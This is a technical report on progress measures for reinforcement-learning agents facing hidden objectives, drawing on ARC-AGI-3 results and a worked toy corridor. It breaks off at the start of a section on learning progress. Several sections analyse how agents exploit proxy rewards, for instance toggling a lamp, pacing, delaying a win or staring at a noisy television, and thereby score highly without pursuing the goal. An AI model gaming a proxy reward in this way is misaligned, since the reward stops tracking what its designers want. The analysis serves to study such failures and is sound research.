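# Progress measures for agents whose objective is hidden

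## What the agent knows, what is hidden, and when it learns the outcome

A progress measure is any number that someone assigns to a step, or to an unfinished attempt, to indicate how far an agent has come. An agent here is a program that acts, sees what happens and acts again. Chess programs have long relied on such numbers. They can count the pieces on each side at every move, while the result of the game comes only at the end. The subject belongs mostly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, a designer who wants a robot to reach a door can reward it for every metre it gets closer.

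That recipe assumes that somebody has told the agent what counts as success, or at least built it into the rewards. In some environments nobody has done either, so the agent faces a *hidden objective*, a goal that determines success but is never stated to it. Its only dependable information about that goal is the *outcome signal*, the environment's report of success or failure at the end of an attempt, or *episode*. Until then the agent has to act on other signals, so we need to know which signals computed during the episode can stand in for the outcome and how badly they can mislead.

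### A benchmark that withholds the goal

The clearest current example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games for testing AI systems, released in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format. The agent sees a frame, a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. It takes one action and receives the next frame, or a short run of frames if something moves. Nothing happens between actions. Each game offers some subset of five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, and nobody explains what any of them does. The games contain no words, digits or familiar symbols. The official prompt for a language model essentially contains only the information that it is playing a game, an instruction to try to win, and the format for replies.

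Each game is a series of levels, and a level ends when the agent meets its win condition. Completing a level is the only feedback that is certainly about the objective. A few games also give the player lives to lose, which is a kind of feedback. A frame might show a bar filling up, but the agent can't be sure the bar is related to winning.

An agent can't get far by trying every possibility. In games that allow clicks, it can have 4,102 different inputs to choose from at each turn, and the grid can in principle show 16^4096 different frames. Yet people can solve these games. The Foundation tried each one on ten members of the public, without instructions, and considered only games that at least two of them solved in full. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. The Foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the environments therefore means that at least two of the ten testers solved each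 game, not that every tester did.

### A corridor with a key

ARC-AGI-3 games are too large to calculate with by hand, so the calculations from here on use the following toy world.

A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5. The agent starts in cell 2. A key lies in cell 0, and the agent picks it up on arrival. The exit is cell 5. The agent has three buttons, which step left, step right and toggle a lamp. The lamp button works from any cell and affects only the lamp. Pressing left in cell 0 or right in cell 5 uses a step without moving the agent. The screen shows the agent's cell, the key until the agent takes it, the exit, the lamp (lit or dark) and a counter of the steps taken. If the agent reaches the exit with the key, the episode ends with outcome 1. Otherwise it ends after 20 steps with outcome 0. Reaching the exit without the key has no effect.

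The shortest solution takes 7 steps, two to the left and then five to the right. The agent isn't given this description and starts with only a picture and three unlabelled buttons.

The lamp is a *distractor*, a part of the observation that changes but has no bearing on the objective. The step counter is nearly a distractor too. It is relevant to the deadline, but it advances the same way whether the agent plays well or badly.

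### State, observation, policy and return

The *state* is everything about the environment that affects what happens next, whether or not the agent can see it. In the corridor, it consists of the agent's cell, whether the agent holds the key, the lamp's setting and the number of steps used. If we ignore the step count, there are 20 states in which the episode is still running. The agent can be in cells 1 to 5 without the key or in cells 0 to 4 with it, which gives ten combinations, and each can occur with either of the lamp's two settings.

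The *observation* is what the agent sees at a step. In the corridor, the screen shows the whole state. If the screen didn't show the key, an agent in cell 3 would see the same picture whether or not it had the key, although success is two steps away with the key and eight without it. ARC-AGI-3 games can have hidden state of this kind, and the Foundation's testing software distinguishes states using both the frame and the hidden state.

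An *action* is one button press. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives each action a probability based on what the agent has seen so far. When the screen omits something that matters, a good policy has to use earlier observations as well as the current one.

A *reward* is a number that follows an action. In the corridor the reward is 1 on the winning step and 0 on every other. The *return* adds up the rewards of an episode of T steps, shrinking the later ones by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

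G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T

With γ = 0.9, the seven-step solution has a return of 0.9⁶, about 0.53. A win on the last permitted step has a return of 0.9¹⁹, about 0.14, and a failure has a return of 0. With γ = 1, a slow win is worth as much as a fast one. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Together these parts make up a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations Ω, a discount factor, and three functions. T(s' | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s' after action a in state s. O(o | s') is the probability of seeing observation o in the new state. R(s, a, s') is the reward for the move. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Usually the agent either knows R or receives its value at every step as a useful guide. When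 the objective is hidden, the agent doesn't know R and learns about it only from the verdict.

An agent can therefore finish learning how a world works before it starts to learn what counts as success there. Another corridor could look the same and respond to the buttons in the same way, but have the agent win by standing in cell 4 with the lamp lit. Until the agent meets one of the two winning conditions, it cannot tell which corridor it is in. It could predict every frame up to that point perfectly and still not know what it is supposed to do.

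Appearances may hint at the objective. If a key and an exit are on the same screen, anyone familiar with doors might guess that the key opens the exit. ARC-AGI-3's developers removed hints that depend on culture, including recognisable keys, and kept those that come from basic ideas of objects, shapes, simple physics and purposeful movement. Even with a hint, the agent is still guessing about R until an outcome supports the guess.

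### Who else knows the goal

That the agent does not know the objective leaves open whether anyone does, and a good deal turns on this.

In ARC-AGI-3 the designers know. They wrote every win condition, so they could also write a program that computes, from the true state, how far the agent is from winning. For the corridor that program is one line. If the agent is in cell x, the number of steps still needed is

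d = x + 5 without the key, and d = 5 − x with it.

The value is 7 at the start and falls by one with each step of the shortest solution. The Foundation has something similar for its own games. Its validation software represents a level as a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them, and marks the winning states. Where the graph is complete, anyone could read the distance to a win from it.

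Such knowledge applies to only one game, so an agent can't use it in a new one. More general help designed around particular games can also fail to transfer to others. The Foundation reports that software from Duke University, designed around three public games, raised the Opus 4.6 model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

In other settings nobody can state the goal, but the outcome is still observed. An audience laughs or doesn't, and a new alloy survives the test rig or cracks, though no engineer could have written down beforehand which alloys would survive. The corridor becomes a case of this kind if it is a sealed box with a light that shows 1 or 0 at the end of each episode. Nobody can then write the formula for d, so any measure tied to success has to be extracted from the record of what the agent did and how each episode turned out.

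Sometimes the agent doesn't even learn the outcome. Simone Parisi and colleagues formalized this in 2024 as the *monitored Markov decision process*. The environment produces rewards, but the agent sees them only through a monitor, a separate process with its own state, actions and possibly penalties. The monitor might be a person the agent has to ask to watch, or a sensor it has to switch on. It passes on either the reward or a blank. The agent's task is still to collect as much reward as it can, including reward it never sees.

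In a variation on the corridor, the screen shows the verdict only while the lamp is lit, and the lamp starts dark. The seven-step solution still succeeds, but the agent sees a blank instead of the verdict. A learner that records blanks as zeros will conclude that taking the key to the exit fails. A better learner treats the blank as missing information, takes an eighth step to light the lamp in some episodes, and drops that step once it is sure of the outcome. The lamp matters for learning but not for success, so it is hard to classify under any scheme that divides the screen into relevant and irrelevant parts. The original corridor has no monitor, and the verdict always arrives.

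### Why the outcome alone is a weak guide

An agent could simply ignore everything except the verdict. Until its first success, though, every episode has a return of 0, so every policy it has tried looks equally good, and it may as well press buttons at random. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is

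E[N] = p + 2p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

This causes little difficulty in the corridor. About 8.5% of the 3²⁰ possible sequences of twenty button presses contain a win, so random play succeeds after about 12 episodes on average.

For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation's threshold for accepting a level was that random play should solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. An agent playing randomly should therefore expect to wait at least 10,000 attempts for its first success. At exactly that rate, it still has a 37% chance of no success after 10,000 attempts, and it needs about 30,000 for a 95% chance of at least one. The agent learns almost nothing from each failure, because it could have predicted that failure with 99.99% confidence. The threshold evidently does not apply to the opening levels, which the developers made easy on purpose. On the first level of the game ls20, random play wins once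 in 355 attempts. But the Foundation's design rules call for at least six levels in a game, and the wait starts again on each level.

The official test also leaves little time to wait for a lucky success. It stops an agent that has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human player. If that player needs 20 actions, the agent gets 100, enough for five attempts of 20 actions each. Random play at the threshold rate would have about a 0.05% chance of succeeding in at least one of them. An agent that does well under these rules is therefore guided by something other than the verdict.

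### How far current models get

Some models now do very well, though their scores depend on the *harness*, the software that passes frames to a model and returns its actions to the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports scores separately for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's maker designed to preserve the model's reasoning from one turn to the next and to condense long conversations.

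When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* put Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37%, while the Foundation's April revision put Opus 4.6 first at 0.50%. The next models did no better, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6* records a modest rise with Opus 4.8. Scores rose sharply in July, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, and again in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

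| Model | Official test or Standard harness | With the provider's context features | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | ARC Prize |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – | ARC Prize |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – | Alberto |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% (Provider Adapter) | ARC Prize |

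The 38.3% figure is the least reliable in the table. OpenAI obtained it with its own software, by retaining the model's reasoning and condensing old context. It titled the announcement *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two numbers may not come from the same set of games. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted the principle behind the run. He considers it fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software custom-made for the benchmark.

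For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself. With the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even at the setting "none". So the best system can now do well on these games despite the hidden objective, but its score depends heavily on what it can retain of its earlier thinking. ARC Prize adds that the games are deterministic, with closed-ended mechanics and goals, and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. The scores also do not show how an agent without a frontier model's background knowledge would learn such games from scratch, and for that agent the arithmetic of 10,000 attempts still holds.

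The ARC Prize 2026 competition, a separate contest on the same benchmark, is still running as of early October. Entrants must publish their code, and their agents run without internet access, so they cannot use models available only through a company's servers. ARC Prize has awarded a first interim prize of $37,500. Submissions close on 2 November, and ARC Prize plans to announce the results on 4 December 2026.

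### Training, steering and evaluating

People use progress measures for three different jobs, and a measure that suits one of them may be useless or harmful in another.

In training, the measure changes the policy itself. The designer turns it into *intermediate reward*, reward that the agent receives before the outcome is known, and the learning algorithm makes the behavior that earned the reward more likely. It also reinforces behavior that the measure rewards by mistake. For example, if a designer rewards the corridor agent for changes on the screen, thousands of episodes can make it very good at toggling the lamp.

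In steering, the policy stays fixed and the measure helps the agent choose what to do next within an episode. GPT-6 Astra's notes serve a similar purpose. ARC Prize found that the model kept track of objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation that it invented as it went along. A corridor agent that sees the key vanish might take that as a sign of progress and look for a place where the key makes a difference. If the guess is wrong, the agent has wasted part of an episode. While steering, the agent can use only its observations so far, its memory and its prior knowledge. It cannot use the formula for d unless it works the formula out itself.

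After the episode, a person evaluating how far the agent got may use the complete record, the outcome and, if the designers kept it, the true state. Suppose the agent fails two episodes in the corridor. In one, it ends in cell 4 with the key, so d = 1. In the other, it ends on the exit without the key, so d = 10, the largest possible value. The outcome is 0 both times, and a casual viewer of the final screens would probably say that the agent on the exit had come closer. ARC-AGI-3's score is based on outcomes for whole levels. It counts completed levels and adjusts for the number of actions used, so it cannot distinguish between two agents that fail on the same level.

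A designer who knows the true state can use d for training and evaluation. If the designer doesn't know it, the most readily available information is what appears on the screen, and the simplest option is to reward any change there.

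## Rewarding visible change, novelty and surprise

The rule for rewarding visible change fits on one line. If x_t is the frame before an action and x_{t+1} the frame after it, the agent earns

c_t = 1 if x_{t+1} ≠ x_t, and c_t = 0 otherwise.

In any game with a screen, a program can compute how much the screen changes, how rarely the agent has seen a frame, and how badly the agent predicted it. None of these measures uses the objective, so each is useful only to the extent that change, novelty or surprise correlates with success.

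### Any change at all

The idea behind c_t is that an action with no effect is wasted. We can prove this for a deterministic game whose screen shows the whole state. If a winning sequence contains a press that changes only the step count, deleting that press gives a shorter sequence that also wins, so the shortest solution never contains such a press.

Avoiding presses that change nothing can save a lot of time when there are thousands of actions. Suppose 40 of the 4,096 cells on an ARC-AGI-3 screen respond to a click, and a level needs three particular clicks in a row. An agent that clicks randomly over the whole screen gets them right about once in 69 billion tries. If it clicks randomly among only the 40 cells that respond, it gets them right once in 64,000 tries, about a million times more often, without knowing anything about the goal.

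The program StochasticGoose won a contest this way in the summer of 2025, on six preview games released before the full benchmark. It scored 12.58%, completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, a small research company in Zurich, wrote the program in two weeks. In *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), Machine Learning Street Talk's interview with the Tufa team, he recalls that he first tried to reward the agent for frames it predicted badly. He couldn't get that working in time, so he assumed that any change of frame is interesting.

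StochasticGoose uses a neural network to estimate, from the current frame, the chance that each action will change the frame. The agent favours actions with a high estimate, and the network keeps learning from the results. In the game vc33, ARC Prize observed the agent make nearly 350 clicks without any effect before it had learned what was clickable. A quirk of the preview games made this learning easier. Smit explains that even the timer bar stayed still after an action with no effect, so any change on the screen meant that the action was valid.

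The network did not estimate which changes lead to a win. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the contest's top two entries as informed search that explored as many actions as possible in the hope of hitting a winning combination. The signal narrowed the search, but winning still depended on chance. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games had been too easy for random search.

### What the corridor agent earns for change

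Suppose c_t becomes a training reward in the corridor, so that the agent gets one point per changed frame on top of the outcome reward. The step counter advances with every press, so even a press into a wall changes the frame. An agent that dithers for 20 steps therefore gets 20 points, while one that solves the task in seven steps gets 7, plus 1 for the outcome. The highest-scoring episode brings the key to the exit, but only on step 20, for a total of 21.

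Discounting doesn't fix this. With γ = 0.9 and an outcome worth W points, an agent that wins on step T has a return of

G = 10 + 0.9^(T−1) × (W − 9).

If W is below 9, the last term is negative and moves toward zero as T grows, so later wins are better. An early win is preferable only if the designer makes the outcome worth more than nine changed frames. Without discounting, no value of W is large enough, because a win on step 20 always earns 13 points more than a win on step 7.

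As long as the counter is visible, a reward for change effectively rewards the agent for keeping the episode going, which can be useful. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that one point for every moment alive is enough for a high score in some Atari games, including Breakout. Breakout ends when the player runs out of lives, so surviving and doing well are much the same. But the corridor ends early only when the agent succeeds, so there the same reward discourages success.

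The obvious fix is to mask the counter by blanking out that part of the screen before comparing frames. Pressing into a wall then earns nothing, but pressing the lamp button 20 times still earns 20. If the lamp is masked too, the agent can still earn 20 by pacing between cells 2 and 3. No winning episode earns more than that. Getting from cell 2 to the exit takes an odd number of moves, so a winning episode has at most 19, and the reward for the outcome brings its total to at most 20.

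Counting changed pixels doesn't help either. *The Game I Cannot Play* (2026), a personal blog post, describes an ARC-AGI-3 agent that repeated whichever actions changed the most pixels. The agent also detected objects and adapted its strategy, but it scored zero. One blogger's attempt isn't much evidence, but the post plausibly attributes the failure to the program being able to record that an action changed 201 pixels but not to interpret the change.

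### Paying only for what is new

Pacing and lamp-pressing both exploit the fact that the agent can earn the same reward again and again. A novelty bonus prevents this by shrinking as a frame becomes familiar. A common form is

b(x) = β / √N(x),

where N(x) is the number of times the agent has seen frame x and β sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns half of that, and the hundredth a tenth. To keep count, the program usually stores a *hash* of each frame, a short code that comes out the same whenever the frame is the same.

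Rewarding novelty assumes that success lies in a state the agent hasn't visited. Before the first win, this is true for any goal, as long as the winning state looks different from every other state. But the agent also hasn't visited a huge number of states where it will never win.

A visible step counter defeats the bonus within an episode. No two frames match, so N(x) starts over at every step and the agent earns as much bonus by standing still as by exploring. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, met this problem in the preview games, which display the number of steps left before the level restarts. Their program masks parts of the screen that are probably status bars before it computes the hash. They report that this substantially reduces the number of states it treats as distinct.

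Their agent uses novelty to choose actions, but it doesn't learn or receive a bonus. It builds a graph in which each point is a masked frame and each arrow is an action it has tried. If the current frame has untested actions, the agent tries one at random. Otherwise, it follows the shortest known route to a frame that has some. In games that use clicks, it first divides the screen into patches of a single colour and treats each patch as one button, which cuts down the 4,096 possible clicks. It also sorts the patches into five priority levels by size, shape and colour, with probable status bars last.

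Rudakov and colleagues added these components to a random agent one at a time, with a limit of 4,000 interactions per game. Their results are medians of five runs:

- The random agent solved 9 levels, 6 in the three private games and 3 in the three public ones.
- Dividing the screen into patches brought the public games vc33 and ft09 to 5 and 2 levels. It also made one level of the private game lp85 solvable.
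- Preferring untested actions, without using the graph to travel back to them, made things slightly worse. The agent solved only 4 levels of as66, another private game.
- The full method solved 19 levels, 10 private and 9 public.

With about the same number of interactions, an agent from the same contest that had GPT-4.1 write code to play the games solved 5 private levels, one fewer than random play.

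Part of the improvement had little to do with novelty. On vc33 and ft09, the full method did no better within 4,000 interactions than random clicking on patches, so knowing where to click was enough. Seven of the 10 private levels came from as66. The comparison doesn't include a version with the graph but no mask, so we can't tell how much the masking contributed.

With the contest's full allowance of eight hours, or up to 96,000 steps per game, the method solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. That was 11 more levels with 24 times as many steps. The method never got past the second level of ls20, where the number of possible states becomes too large to search.

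Because of a bug, the version that Rudakov and colleagues entered in the contest solved only 12 private levels, compared with a median of 16 in their later runs. The program failed to mark an action as tested if it reset the game. When that action was the nearest untested one, the agent kept returning to it and resetting the game. A novelty-seeking agent can repeat an action indefinitely if that action always counts as new.

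Masking a status bar can hide information that matters. From the second level of ls20 onwards, the player can pick up objects that refill the remaining steps. A program that masks the bar treats a position with three steps left as identical to the same position with forty.

### The best-paid tour of the corridor

Suppose the counter is masked and the corridor agent earns a point the first time it sees each frame in an episode. The ten combinations of cell and key in a running episode, plus the winning position, make 11 pictures. Each can appear with the lamp lit or dark, so there are 22 distinct frames, and half of them differ from the other half only in the lamp.

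The agent has already seen the starting frame, which leaves 21 new ones. The highest-scoring route goes right to the exit without the key, toggles the lamp, goes back to cell 1, toggles it again and takes the key. Then it toggles the lamp once in every cell on its way back to the exit. Each of the 20 steps produces a new frame, and the agent wins on the last permitted step. An agent that avoids the exit scores less than this, but it can still earn 19 points by collecting 19 new frames, while the seven-step solution earns only 8.

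The table shows how much each version of the reward would pay, including the point for the outcome.

| One point for | 20 lamp presses | Pacing between two cells | Seven-step solution | Best-paid episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any change or new frame, counter visible | 20 | 20 | 8 | 21, winning on step 20 |
| any change, counter masked | 20 | 20 | 8 | 21, winning on step 20 |
| any change, counter and lamp masked | 0 | 20 | 8 | 20, with or without a win |
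| a new frame, counter masked | 1 | 1 | 8 | 21, winning on step 20 |
| a new frame, counter and lamp masked | 0 | 1 | 8 | 11, winning on step 13 at the earliest |

The last row looks like a good progress measure, but to build it the designer had to know that the lamp is irrelevant. In the other corridor from the first section, where the agent wins by standing in cell 4 with the lamp lit, the same mask would hide half of the objective.

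If the program keeps its counts from one episode to the next, the distortion is temporary, because the corridor's frames all become familiar and the bonus fades, leaving only the outcome. In a game with far more frames than the agent can visit, the bonus may not fade in the time available.

### When actions began to cost points

Smit says in the interview that the organizers then hardened the benchmark against methods like his. They made the games more difficult, and they changed the timer bar so that it moves even when an action does nothing else. They also made the number of actions central to the score. If a level takes the human baseline h actions and the agent a actions, *ARC-AGI-3* defines the level's score as

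S = min(1.15, h/a)².

An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the human earns 1% for the level. Smit says a brute-force method's score goes "to zero quite quickly" and is already close to zero at two or three times the human baseline. That exaggerates a little, since the formula gives 25% and 11% at those points. Machine Learning Street Talk puts it more strongly in the episode's description, saying that StochasticGoose collapsed once efficiency scoring and unseen games were introduced.

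Efficiency scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the preview's 12.58% was already an efficiency score, based on preliminary human data. Extensive searching lowered scores in the preview too. The graph explorer completed 12 levels but took 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%, less than the 8.04% scored by the agent that used GPT-4.1, which completed 5 levels in 11,890 actions.

The gap is large on the sixth level of vc33, which needs about 50 actions, according to the Foundation. The graph explorer solved it in four runs out of five, with a median of 69,000 steps. If the level hasn't changed since the preview, that median earns about one two-millionth of full marks. The official test's limit on actions would have stopped the agent long before it solved the level. StochasticGoose made 350 fruitless clicks on another level, which people finish in five actions, and the limit there would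 have stopped it after about 25.

Smit's team has since dropped this approach. Its successor to StochasticGoose, a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code, won ARC Prize's first 2026 milestone prize. The second-placed entry, Reki, still uses frame changes, but only to rule out actions. When clicking on a type of object never changes anything, Reki stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. This use is easier to justify than rewarding change, because an action without effect is probably useless, while an action with an effect may or may not be useful.

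Some of these games require little exploration. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, the best current model, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

### Surprise as a reward

Exact counting doesn't work well when an agent almost never sees the same picture twice, as in a three-dimensional game where every step shifts the view slightly. With a *prediction-error bonus*, the agent instead trains a model to predict what it will see next, and the reward is the size of the model's error. Errors should be large in unfamiliar places and shrink with experience. Using this bonus relies on the same assumption about success as rewarding novelty does, and on the further assumption that the agent will learn with practice to predict whatever it can't predict now.

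Predicting raw pixels works badly. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict where each leaf will be, so it would stay curious about the leaves forever, even though they don't affect it. The paper uses two neural networks to produce a description of the screen that leaves such things out.

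The *inverse model* receives two successive frames and guesses which action the agent took between them. To do this it first turns each frame x into a short list of numbers φ(x), its *features*. The leaves don't help it guess the action, so training gives it no reason to put them into the features. The *forward model* receives the current features and the action, and predicts the next features. The reward is its squared error,

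r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(x_{t+1}) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²,

where φ̂ is the prediction and η sets the scale. The agent learns to maximize the sum of this reward and whatever reward the game provides.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a version of Doom. The agent had to find a vest in a map of nine rooms, and the game's only reward was one point for reaching it. The best route from the farthest room takes about 350 steps. The researchers found the curiosity reward crucial for solving the task. In Super Mario Bros., their agent crossed a significant part of the first level with no game reward.

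Burda and colleagues extended this to 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. During training, they withheld the game score and the end-of-episode signal, because that signal can also reveal the objective. Agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-model features and in 70% with features from a network with fixed random weights. Agents that predicted raw pixels did poorly in every environment.

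The authors suggest that agents with no access to the score achieve this result because of how people design games. In Breakout, every brick the player breaks leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict and therefore more interesting to the agent. Losing the last life restores the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it sees more new patterns by playing well.

The link doesn't always hold. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones, and doing better than random play doesn't take much skill. So we should be careful about applying the 75% figure to environments that nobody designed to be interesting.

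*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bonus that doesn't require predicting the future. A network with fixed random settings turns each frame into features f(x), and a second network is trained to reproduce those features on frames the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's error, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖². This error is small for frames similar to the training frames and larger for unfamiliar ones, so the bonus works like one based on visit counts that generalize to similar frames.

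"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" mainly tests its method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard because rewards are rare. The paper presents the method as the first known to beat the average human score there without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. The method occasionally completed the first level.

A bonus based on visit counts may work as well as newer ones. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) attached several bonuses to the same learning algorithm and tuned them on Montezuma's Revenge. An approximate visit count matched the newer bonuses and reached 5,000 points within 200 million frames. The comparison isn't entirely fair to random network distillation, which ran without some of the techniques critical to its original result. But it suggests that some of the progress on this game came from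 better learning algorithms rather than better bonuses.

### The noisy television

Some things stay unpredictable however long the agent practises. The standard example is a television that shows random noise. Its next picture is always a surprise, so an agent that seeks surprise may stay in front of it indefinitely. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

To add the equivalent of a small television to the corridor, suppose the lamp button sets the lamp by a coin toss instead of toggling it, and the reward is the squared error in predicting whether the lamp will be lit (1) or dark (0). Once the agent has learned how everything else works, its other predictions are perfect, but its best prediction for the lamp is 1/2, which gives a squared error of 1/4 at every press.

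Pressing the button 20 times therefore earns 5 points in every episode. Winning takes seven moves, which leaves room for at most 13 presses and a total of at most 13/4 + 1 = 4.25 points, so the best policy is to keep pressing the button and never win.

Now suppose the lamp flickers at random on every step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1/4 per step without giving anything up. Winning on step 20 earns 5 + 1 = 6, more than any failure, so the agent delays the win but doesn't forgo it, as it does when it can produce noise on demand. A television in one room of a maze is between these cases, because the agent has to stay in the room to watch.

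This difference also explains the limits of inverse-model features. A lamp that flickers by itself doesn't help the model predict the agent's action, so the features can leave it out. If the lamp changes only when the agent presses a button, a change in the lamp is strong evidence that the agent pressed it, so the features will include the lamp and its noise. In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving an agent in a three-dimensional maze control of a television. They conclude that an agent that causes the randomness can reward itself without making progress.

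Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, measured how a television affects exploration by counting the different states an agent visited in small grid worlds of four and six rooms. Without a television, agents rewarded for plain prediction error explored more than agents with no bonus. They largely stopped exploring when there was a television they could operate.

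Their remedy is to have the model predict its own unavoidable error, σ̂², and subtract it from the reward:

r = (prediction error)² − ησ̂².

In the corridor with the coin-toss lamp, a well-trained model would predict a variance of 1/4, so with η = 1 the average reward for pressing the button would be 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. Agents with this correction kept exploring when the television was present. The method depends on the model estimating the noise accurately. Other remedies reward improvement in predictions, or information gained, instead of prediction error.

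Random network distillation can be distracted by a television even though f(x) is a fixed function of the frame and contains no randomness. A television with a few channels causes little lasting distraction, because the network eventually learns them all. If the pictures never repeat, each one is unfamiliar and the error stays high. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tests this in a maze where the agent is supposed to look for a red box but can watch television at any time. Random network distillation gave its largest bonuses for watching television. With a modified version, which rewards how new a surprise is rather than how large it is, the agent watched less and found the box far more often, though television still attracted it most.

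The same distinction probably explains a disagreement about visit counts. Pathak and colleagues write that counting methods suffer from this problem too, while Mavor-Parker and colleagues cite work in which counts reliably avoided noisy televisions in grid worlds. A coin-toss lamp has only two pictures, so the count-based reward for seeing either soon becomes small, but a screen of white noise can keep producing pictures the agent has never seen.

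### When the important change doesn't show

All of these signals can also miss progress. In the version of the corridor where the screen doesn't show the key, an agent that uses a graph of frames might start by going right and trying every button in cells 1 to 5, including at the exit. Nothing happens at the exit, and the agent marks all these actions as tested. Then it goes to cell 0 and picks up the key. Its records don't show that it has the key, and it has already tried every action in the frames from cell 1 to the exit, so it has no reason to return to the exit. Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their method would fail if part of the state were hidden.

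Features can miss a change that is visible on the screen. Pathak and colleagues say that good features should cover both what the agent controls and what it can't control but can be affected by, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. But features learned by predicting the agent's own action need to cover only what the agent controls. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues note that these inverse-model features may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately influence. The agent earns no reward for exploring whatever the features leave out.

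Rewarding visible change also causes problems when effects are delayed or differ in size. If a switch opens a door ten steps later, c_t rewards whatever the agent is doing when the door moves. StochasticGoose's network would not learn that the switch is useful, because it uses only the next frame. And if picking up a key removes four pixels while the lamp recolours the whole background, any reward based on the amount of change will be larger for the lamp.

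### Two goals and one measure

Better masks and better features could fix many of these failures one by one, but there is a limit to this approach. Rudakov and colleagues remark that in a truly new environment, the most interesting things may have nothing to do with the goal. The following argument, which is this report's own, makes the point more precise.

Take the key corridor and its lookalike, the lamp corridor, where the agent wins in cell 4 with the lamp lit. Now compare two records of play, each consisting only of frames and actions:

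- Record A is the seven-step solution, ending at the exit with the key and the lamp dark.
- Record B is three presses long. The agent goes right twice and lights the lamp.

Record A is a win in the key corridor and a failure in the lamp corridor, and record B is the reverse. Let M be any measure that a program computes from the record alone, without the verdict. Each record is the same in both corridors, so its M value is too. If M(A) is larger, M ranks the records wrongly in the lamp corridor. If M(B) is larger, it ranks them wrongly in the key corridor. If they are equal, M can't separate a win from a failure in either corridor.

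With the counter masked, rewards for change and for new frames each give 7 points to record A and 3 to record B. They rank the key corridor records correctly, but only because record A is longer. Once the agent has learned how the corridor works, prediction error gives 0 to both.

Suppose the key corridor has probability q and the lamp corridor 1 − q. Whatever M is, it fails to put the winning record first with probability at least the smaller of q and 1 − q. If the two corridors are equally likely, no measure of this kind can do better than chance on this pair. If 95% of such corridors reward taking the key to the exit, a measure that favours record A will be right 95% of the time. This is how curiosity can do well on Atari, where designers usually make progress look new. Such signals may still help an agent find a first success, since it can stumble on the goal while following a measure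 that ranks many episodes wrongly.

A language model that judges progress from the frames has the same limit. Its guesses about the goal are more likely to be right, but they are still guesses. In the Machine Learning Street Talk interview, a member of the Tufa team says that their agents often decide that the goal is to run the energy bar down to its minimum, and then find it very hard to give up that idea. The bar is plainly visible and changes every turn, but emptying it has nothing to do with winning.

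## Rewarding what the agent learns about the world and the goal

A prediction-error bonus keeps rewarding an agent in front of a noisy television because the error there never shrinks. A designer can avoid this by rewarding the reduction in error over time, which researchers call *learning progress*, instead of the error itself. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller that seeks situations in which it expects its predictions to become more reliable.

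### Improvement instead of error

Suppose a model predicts something with squared error e₁ before a round of training and e₂ after it. A simple measure of learning progress is

log e₁ − log e₂.

Only the ratio of the two errors matters, so halving a small error earns as much as halving a large one.

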